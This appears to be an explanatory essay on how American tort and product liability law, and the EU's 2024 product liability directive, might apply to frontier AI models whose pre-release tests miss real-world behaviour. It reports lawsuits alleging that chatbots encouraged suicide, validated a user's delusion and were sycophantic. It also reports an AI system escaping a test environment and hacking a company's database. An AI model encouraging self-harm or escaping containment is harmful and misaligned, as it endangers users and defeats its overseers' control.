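# Product liability and the testing gap for frontier AI models

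## How product liability works and how a frontier model is made

Under product liability law, those who make or sell a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes. It is part of tort law, which lets people seek money in court from whoever injured them. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have developed through cases about soft-drink bottles, cars, machines and drugs. In the last few years, families have begun to bring product liability claims over AI chatbots. Legal scholars disagree about whether the same rules suit frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

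Much of the difficulty concerns testing. A developer, the company that trains a model, tests it before release, but those tests show only part of what the model can or will do in use. The testing gap is the difference between what the tests show and what the model can or will do. How the law should treat this gap depends on how ordinary product liability rules work and how developers make and release models.

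### Negligence, the default rule

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It applies by default to nearly everything people and companies do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty that everyone owes, with or without a contract, to avoid harming the person or property of anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

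Duty is usually easy to establish when the injury is physical, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care. It is harder to establish when the plaintiff has lost only money or suffered only distress, because courts recognise a duty in those cases only in narrow circumstances. Courts also sometimes reject a duty for policy reasons. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the rule that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold a driving licence, even though it is foreseeable that some will drive badly.

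Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. California juries have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Expert opinion and industry practice count as evidence, and a breach of a safety statute counts heavily. Lawyers often put the idea as a formula, which goes back to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should have taken a precaution if

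B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Where a precaution would only lower the probability, the right-hand side is the drop in probability times the loss.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, not just the conduct as a whole. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that it should have run, and the model later gives someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff must show that running the test would have changed something, for instance by leading the developer to hold the model back or add safeguards. Courts relax this burden when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In many failure-to-warn cases, as Ramakrishnan notes, they presume that the plaintiff would have heeded a proper warning.

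Damage is the injury itself. Compensation is meant to match the victim's loss. If the defendant acted with reckless indifference to other people's rights, a jury may add punitive damages beyond that loss to punish or deter.

### From contract to section 402A

In the nineteenth century, most people hurt by a product could not sue its maker, because a tort claim required a contract with the maker and the buyer's contract was with the shop. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the history as a series of responses to new technology. The car led courts to drop the contract requirement. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could be liable in negligence to people who had never dealt with it. Mass production then led to strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for harm without proof of carelessness.

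The standard example in product liability is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The injured person cannot know what went wrong on the bottling line, but the manufacturer can inspect and keep records. It can also spread the cost of the occasional accident across all its customers through insurance or higher prices. For these reasons, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, wrote strict liability into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* in 1965. A Restatement summarises the law and does not bind courts, but the vast majority of states adopted this section.

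Section 402A applies to anyone in the business of selling a product who sells it "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable for the resulting physical harm even if it "exercised all possible care" and the victim bought nothing from it. The rule applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user without substantial change, and it does. In caveats that LSU Law reproduces with the text, the Institute expressed no opinion on harm to bystanders, on products that others will process or substantially change before they reach the user, or on component parts. These open questions all matter for a model that other companies build on.

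### The kinds of defect

By the 1990s courts were sorting defects into three kinds, and the Institute adopted these categories in its *Restatement (Third)* on products, published in 1998. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, prints both Restatements next to the cases.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The seller is liable no matter how careful it was. To find a defect, a court needs to know what the intended design was, and the Texas Supreme Court decided *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007) on this point. The rear axle of a pickup truck with about 4,100 miles on it had come apart. The owner said this caused his crash, while Ford said the crash tore the axle loose. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the state Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had never asked the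 jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output.

A design defect is a danger built into every unit of the product. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe".

A warning defect is defined similarly, but with instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. The product is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by giving reasonable instructions or warnings, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

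### Two tests for a bad design

Courts have used two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against feasible alternatives.

*Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009) distinguishes marginal and aggregate versions of the second test. In the marginal version, the court asks whether the maker could have sold a safer product of the same kind at acceptable cost. In the aggregate version, it asks whether the whole category does more harm than good, so a product could be defective even if nobody knows how to make it safer. Twerski and Henderson say that American courts have never imposed aggregate liability, and think the courts are right not to.

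The two professors were the reporters, or lead drafters, of the *Restatement (Third)*, and they candidly explain why a body of law called strict came to resemble negligence. Section 402A was written for manufacturing defects and a few designs so bad that the product defeats its own purpose. Strict liability works for both because the product's failure is evident without judging anyone's choices. Ordinary design cases, in which the product works as intended but someone still gets hurt, rarely reached juries before the mid-1970s. When they did, courts found that they needed some standard of reasonableness. A car could always be made heavier or slower to reduce injuries, but the fact that someone was hurt doesn't establish that it should have been. So courts weighed risks against benefits while still citing section 402A and calling the liability strict.

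Twerski and Henderson wrote section 2(b) to express Learned Hand's formula in plain words. The alternative design is the untaken precaution, and "not reasonably safe" means that the precaution would have been worth its cost. They kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself because, they say, they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". Some thought they had killed it anyway. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared*, a law-review article attacking section 2(b), describes it as a wish list from American manufacturers that leaves victims with something more restrictive than negligence.

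Scholars disagree about how far courts have followed section 2(b). Twerski and Henderson claim that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that most courts use some form of risk-utility test but that few have adopted this demanding version. They probably differ partly because the rule judges declare doesn't always match the evidence they require before letting a case proceed. Twerski and Henderson were also assessing a rule they had helped draft. All three agree that risk-utility balancing dominates, which matters more to a developer facing a claim over a model's design than the points on which they disagree.

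Product liability still differs from negligence in some ways. The jury judges the product, so the plaintiff need not show who in the company was careless or when. Retailers and distributors can be liable as well as the maker. A minority of states still apply a consumer expectations test. Most courts hold a seller only to what it could have known at the time of sale (a limit close to what Europeans call the development-risk defence), but a small minority of states judge the design by what people know at the time of trial. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of standards, some stricter and some closer to negligence, in proportions that vary a good deal from state to state.

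A plaintiff can also prove a defect through the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer one from the way the product failed, without evidence of what exactly was wrong. Ramakrishnan likens it to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. Jurors may decline to draw either inference. The malfunction doctrine is also not available everywhere. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court said that a malfunction alone is generally not enough, and that the plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

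### A faulty airbag

A hypothetical case shows the rules working as intended. A driver is hurt when her airbag bursts and throws metal into the car. The maker's drawings specify the thickness of the inflator's casing. An engineer measures the casing from her car, finds it too thin and compares it with others from the same batch. The casing has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the specification, so the maker pays damages however good its quality control was.

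Suppose instead that the casing is exactly as drawn, but the airbag inflates so hard that it injures small adults in low-speed crashes. Every unit does this, so the claim is about design. Engineers can put a small dummy in the seat, run the car into a barrier at a fixed speed and measure the force on the dummy's neck, with much the same result each time. They can then fit an inflator with a gentler first stage, which other carmakers already use, and repeat the test. Suppose the gentler inflator costs $10 more per car and would prevent two serious injuries in every 100,000 cars, at an average loss of $1 million each. The expected saving is $20 per car. Because the change costs less than it saves, leaving it out makes the design defective under the risk-utility test. If the inflator cost $30 more per car, the plaintiff would probably lose unless she could offer a better alternative.

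The remaining rules also fit airbags. If an airbag could injure a baby in a rear-facing seat, the carmaker can print a warning on the sun visor. If the airbag goes off on a smooth road without a collision, a court that accepts the malfunction doctrine can let the jury infer a defect. Each accident hurts the people in or near one car, so an insurer can estimate the losses and set a premium. A fault across millions of cars may still ruin a supplier, however.

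### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A programmer writes the function in ordinary software, but in a modern AI model it consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, which nobody picked individually and which people largely cannot interpret. Ramakrishnan traces how developers arrive at the weights, with somewhat different people making the decisions at each stage.

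The first stage is pre-training. The developer's staff choose the data, which includes much of the text on the internet and, increasingly, text generated by other models. They obtain computing power, often from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. They also choose the architecture, the high-level structure that organises the weights. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. It repeats this many times. So people decide what the model trains on and what counts as success, while the algorithm searches for the weights. The resulting baseline model can only predict the next piece of a text.

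Further training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, human annotators (or other models) supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses people's judgments to train a second model that scores answers, and then adjusts the first model to score higher. Since early 2025, developers have disclosed heavy use of a third method, in which a model tries many solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. Models trained this way began to produce long chains of intermediate reasoning because this raised their success rate. The developer chooses the problems and the reward, and finds out after training what behaviour the reward has produced.

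The developer puts ordinary software around the trained weights. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and may connect the model to a web browser or a computer terminal so that the model can take actions as well as answer questions. A deployer, which builds the model into its own service, can often change the prompt, add tools and fine-tune a copy. The behavior of a hospital's diagnostic assistant may therefore result from decisions at two companies.

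Before release, staff test what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, how often it does things it should not, and how easily users can get around its restrictions. The developer largely decides which tests to run, what result is good enough and how long to spend. The Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs for safety before sale, but Ramakrishnan finds no comparable American regime for AI models. In 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, brought a suit against OpenAI that partly concerns the company's control over testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

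The developer then chooses how to release the model. Under closed release, users and deployers reach it only through a website or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut off access. Under open release, the developer posts the weights online for anyone to copy and cannot undo the release. People with modest skill can then remove the safeguards. Structured or staged release falls between the two, with access that varies by person or over time. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model with strong hacking abilities from the public and gave it first to selected parties, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

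A developer that keeps the weights private can still change a model after release by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or tightening its safeguards, even while millions of people are using it. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, however, a court judges a defect as of the time of sale or distribution. For risks discovered later, Sharkey points to a duty to warn after the sale, which applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk. A developer that has released the weights openly may still be able to warn users, but it can no longer repair the copies that other people hold.

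Finally, a developer may use a model that it has not released, which is called internal deployment. Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and test other models, and they alone decide whether to do so. This use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence law covers harm from internal deployment instead. Whether product liability covers released models depends first on whether software is a product, which most states have not settled.

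The airbag case rested on three assumptions that are harder to make about frontier models. The first is that people designed the product, so a court can compare it with a specification or a safer design. The second is that tests before sale can show how the product will behave afterwards. The third is that the harm is limited, which matters because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a court can't take more from a company than it has.

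## The view that courts can apply product liability to AI

Some scholars believe courts can handle these difficulties with existing rules. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues this for product liability, largely from history. Because judges changed the rules for the car and again for mass production, she expects them to adapt to AI. In *MacPherson*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stage coach did not fit modern travel. Roger Traynor, a justice of California's supreme court, later observed that factory processes were often secret and beyond the public's understanding. Much the same is true of how developers train frontier models.

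This history is good evidence that judges can change the rules, but weaker evidence that they will do so quickly or in victims' favour. Nearly fifty years passed between *MacPherson* and section 402A. Courts later turned to risk-utility balancing, which moved the law on design defects back towards negligence.

### Making developers look for dangers

Sharkey also argues that liability makes companies produce safety information, which matters for the testing gap. She uses the example of prescription drugs. After clinical trials and review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a drug reaches a much larger and more varied population than the trial volunteers, and new risks almost always emerge. A maker that must pay for harm it failed to warn about has a reason to watch for these risks. It reports what it learns to the FDA, which can impose new requirements. The US Supreme Court has reasoned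 similarly, noting that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that makers know more about their own drugs than the FDA does, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

For AI, this would require a developer to keep watching for new risks after release, even if it had finished its tests beforehand. Such monitoring is easiest for a developer that keeps its weights private. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already recommends continuous monitoring in its framework for AI risk, and Sharkey sees lawsuits as a way to make companies comply.

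Sharkey takes her model for combining lawsuits with regulation from medical devices. As The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains, the FDA traditionally required makers to show that a device was safe and effective before sale, and to make a new submission for each modification. That is impractical for software that keeps changing, so the agency now relies more on monitoring devices in use. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a Supreme Court decision, full FDA approval blocks most product liability claims under state law, but clearance based only on a device being "substantially equivalent" to an existing one does not. Sharkey would refine the rule by letting a suit proceed if the plaintiff has evidence of a risk that the FDA did not weigh when it approved the device.

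Applied to AI, Sharkey's rule would protect a developer against claims over dangers that a regulator had reviewed and accepted, but not over dangers that emerged later. The rule requires a regulator to have reviewed the model, and the United States has no regulator that does this. Sharkey therefore proposes product liability as an interim measure. While nobody knows enough to write good rules yet, lawsuits would put some pressure on developers and produce information for whoever writes the rules later.

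Sharkey thinks product liability can also handle changes that deployers and users make to a model. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a company supplied a turbine without asbestos, and another company added gaskets that contained it. The Supreme Court held that the turbine's maker could still have a duty to warn the workers. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn people or build safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on images of child abuse. The comparison is rather loose, since a gasket is a normal part of a turbine and training on such images is a crime. Her point about component suppliers fits ordinary deployment better. A company that supplies a defective part can be liable for the finished product, so a developer could be liable when its model causes harm inside a deployer's app.

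### Product or service

This view assumes that a model is a product. Courts apply strict liability to products but not to services, partly because they did not want doctors, accountants and architects to be liable when they had taken reasonable care. The distinction is less clear for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court dismissed product liability claims by people who became severely ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the *Winter* court compared the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a chart, and regarded such a book as pure thought and expression. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and doubts that liability should depend on whether its answer was more like the chart or the book.

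Sharkey would have courts look at the reasons for strict liability, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The *Restatement (Third)* supports this approach because it directs courts to consider public policy when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. An Ohio court reasoned this way when it held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool was not a product, because the builder had no mass market across which to spread the cost of accidents. On the same reasoning, Sharkey would treat the version of ChatGPT that everyone uses as a product, while a system fine-tuned on one law firm's files might be a service. She also suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

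Product liability is difficult to apply to an AI model because millions of people can use the same model and have very different conversations with it. A California judge relied on a similar point about social media in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). As Sharkey recounts, the judge accepted that users shared a common algorithm but found that they did not experience the platform uniformly. The judge reasoned that product liability presupposes a static thing, so the platforms were not products. The same year, a federal judge in California reached a different result by considering the platforms' features separately. She asked whether each feature, such as an endless feed or the lack of a screen-time limit, was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. She allowed product liability claims over the features that were more like tangible property.

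In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges the state's courts to go further and treat such features as products. The verdict supports the idea that existing tort law can apply to software design. But the plaintiff won on negligence, so the dispute over whether such features are products matters less than it first appears.

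Sharkey has moved towards a more mixed position. In 2024 she wrote that the massive scale of possible harm justified classifying AI as a product. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey say that treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service, or giving it all immunity will usually be unworkable. They want different rules for different uses and harms, with negligence for some, product liability or strict liability for others, and legislation where needed.

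Abraham and Sharkey are less worried than many scholars about the "black box" problem, that nobody can look inside a model and see why it did something, because a court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably or a design was defective without reconstructing how the model arrived at its answer. They are more concerned about whether tort law can sustain rules that vary with how AI is used, since it has been moving towards uniform rules for centuries. Varied rules seem especially awkward for frontier models, because the same model may serve as a companion, a legal assistant and a programmer, and its developer would have to plan for a different standard in each role.

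### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Orlando in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's Character A.I. app, mainly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

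Commentators disagree about what Judge Conway decided. *Judge* (2025), a Mealey's legal news report, says she ruled that a chatbot is a product and that its output is not protected speech. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, says the app is a product only where the defect lies in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left open whether it is a product.

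Judge Conway gave her reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Florida follows section 402A, which lists examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but does not define the term. Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and cited a failed claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. Courts do sometimes treat the medium that carries the ideas as a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Florida trial court allowed a product liability claim by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit, because the alleged defect was that the app distracted the driver.

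Garcia's complaint covered both content and design. She objected to the chatbots' sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects, and therefore held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as the claims arose from ideas or expressions within it.

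Winston & Strawn's reading is the closest to this text. Conway held that the app was a product for some purposes, so saying that she left the matter open goes too far. But she did not rule that chatbots in general are products, and nobody had yet proved a defect. Mealey's also overstates her position on speech. She said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

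Her line between design and expression is easiest to apply to features such as age checks, which programmers write as ordinary software. It is harder to apply to the human mannerisms. Garcia alleged that characters stuttered to seem nervous and insisted they were real people. The company may have chosen this style, but the user encounters it as words the model generates. The same would be true of a frontier model that encourages a delusion or explains how to make a weapon. If a court treats such output as expression, a model's most serious failures could fall outside product liability even though the app is a product.

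Conway also let claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and provided computing services it needed to run. Conway said Google would not be a supplier merely because the model used technology similar to what Google had published, but could be liable as a component maker if Garcia's further allegations were true. This supports Sharkey's view that liability can reach companies further up the supply chain.

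Another part of the decision is harder to reconcile with Sharkey's argument about information. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting the harm, which required her to show that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing. Conway found the allegation plausible partly because Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its earlier models and written internal reports about them. Companies may respond by studying their models more carefully, or by putting less in writing. The drug makers Sharkey discusses have less choice, because the FDA requires them to submit trial evidence before sale.

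The defendants' main constitutional argument was that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway did not rule on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. There is a separate dispute over whether it protects a company whose own model generates the content. The parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits of the product claims.

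### The cases against OpenAI

A larger group of cases is in California. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits under one judge. They are now called the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request. The Raine family and First County Bank, which is suing over a murder, opposed it. Murphy decided only how and where the courts should handle the cases, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over.

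The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five deaths among them, of people aged 16 to 48, and warns that the lawyers' account is partisan. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn of its risks and designed it to make people dependent on it. They point to its memory for intimate details, its human-like empathy and its tendency to agree with users (sycophancy). The lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of company data. If they do, the cases will give some support to Sharkey's claim that lawsuits force disclosure of information, though a settlement like the one in *Garcia* could stop the process early.

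In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the Raines accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. They could therefore win even if the court finds that ChatGPT is not a product. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI blames the teenager's own misuse of ChatGPT.

Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. The bank's case concerns one of them, Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a parallel federal suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed that suit to continue alongside the bank's state case because the two were not similar enough for the state case to displace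 the federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The ruling therefore did not address whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT.

OpenAI has contested this view in Florida, where survivors and victims' families are suing the company over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Field, 2026). OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that the company could not have known what the gunman planned. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

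Under Conway's approach in Orlando, OpenAI's argument about factual information looks stronger than its claim that ChatGPT is not a product. A complaint that the gunman learned useful facts is about content, while a complaint that OpenAI built a chatbot that encourages violent users is closer to one about design. At least one plaintiff alleges such encouragement. But Conway's decision does not bind other judges. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would settle the matter in that state by declaring chatbots to be products.

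State governments have mostly sued over deception instead of product liability. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Texas sued later that month under its consumer-protection statute (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). A state can win a deception case by showing that the company's statements were misleading, without showing that a safer design existed. These suits could change how developers describe their testing, but they are unlikely to settle whether a model is a product.

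Two of the state cases reach beyond conversations with users. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without the safeguards needed to protect the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories face. Product liability probably does not cover the conduct in this case, because the models involved were experimental.

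Most of the private cases are about harm to one person or a small group, and the rulings so far mostly concern whether and where a case can proceed. *Garcia* settled before either side had to prove what a safer chatbot would have looked like or whether it would have saved the boy. A developer could add and test several of the safeguards that Garcia wanted, such as age checks and a way to report problems, much as a carmaker tests an airbag. But if a frontier model helped someone attack a power grid, the claim would probably depend on abilities that the model acquired in training, and the losses could exceed everything the developer owns. Neither the chatbot cases nor the social media verdict gives much indication of how a court would handle such a claim.

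## The view that product liability should be amended by statute

American courts may take years to decide whether a chatbot is a product, and courts in different states could disagree. Some legislators want to settle the question by statute. They would keep the product liability framework but rewrite its definitions and make defects easier to prove when the victim cannot see how a product works. The most developed example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive on product liability. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws.

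### Software as a product

The directive's definition of a product includes software. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarifies that this includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. European courts therefore do not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The directive treats the developer as the manufacturer.

The same recital excludes information, including the content of e-books and media files. This could revive the dispute over design and expression that Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a drug, the claimant will say the software failed, and the developer may reply that the complaint is about information. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because a model generates its answer as it runs, and the recital excludes the content of files but accepts that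 software can cause damage "through its execution".

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data for most purposes. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the victim can sue that company but not the people who wrote the software. The exemption clearly protects a volunteer who posts a small model online, but it is less clear whether it protects a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services.

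### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so the rule is close to the American consumer-expectations test. The claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, but the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

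The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability by listing every error its chatbot might make.

Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer "that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it causes. For frontier models, this may matter more than the reference to learning. A released model's weights generally stay the same until the developer changes them, so an unexpected behaviour may have been possible from the start but undiscovered. A court would have to decide whether such a model "develops" the behaviour. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create liability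 on their own.

The directive departs furthest from American law in its treatment of updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. So if an update makes a chatbot more sycophantic, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was safe.

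The directive limits liability for missing security updates when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, so a developer that has released its weights openly may face less continuing liability than one that kept the ability to fix its model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. This could include a company that fine-tunes an open model to remove its safeguards.

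### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. The directive does not cover property used only for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination, unless they accompany a kind of damage that it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's terms for an AI agent, which leave the customer to bear the agent's losses. The directive would not help that customer recover lost money.

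Under the directive, member states cannot cap a company's liability, and a company cannot limit it by contract. The company's liability is not reduced when a third party contributes to the harm, such as a hacker who exploits a weakness, but it can be reduced when the victim is at fault. If the company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a public or industry scheme, but they are not required to create one.

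### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile new documents and present technical material understandably.

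The directive then gives the claimant several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product is defective |
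| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption is the most important for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, along with claims that would require the victim to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty, because doing so might require her to understand the model.

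### A claim against a chatbot developer

Suppose a woman in Vilnius who has had an eating disorder starts using a chatbot that an American developer released in January 2027. Over three months the chatbot praises her for skipping meals and helps her plan longer fasts, and she ends up in hospital with a damaged heart. She has the chat logs and her medical records, but she cannot find out how the developer trained the model.

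She can sue the developer as the manufacturer. Because the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative, if it has one. If she had used a health company's app built on the model, she could sue both the company and the developer. Her medical bills and lost earnings count as damage, and Lithuanian law determines whether she can recover for pain and suffering.

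Her records, perhaps with similar complaints from other users, should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. She could ask for the developer's tests of conversations about eating disorders, any reports from staff, and a history of changes to the model. A demand for all the training data would probably be disproportionate, and she could learn little from it. If the developer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, the court presumes a defect.

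Suppose the developer complies. Its tests show that the chatbot usually discourages fasting but sometimes encourages it late in a long conversation. This behavior may not count as an obvious malfunction; the directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The woman would do better to argue that proof is excessively difficult and use the test results to show that a defect is likely.

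Causation is harder, because she was already ill and might have starved herself without the chatbot. The presumption about typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, and few of those involve chatbots. She can use the presumption for excessive difficulty again, but the developer can answer with her medical history. The developer could also try the development-risk defence by arguing that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

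Under the directive, she therefore does not have to explain the model, but she still has to connect its answers to her injury. How much the presumptions help depends partly on where she lives. The recital contrasts a "likely" defect with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so an American plaintiff may already face a burden close to the reduced European one.

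### When the new rules apply

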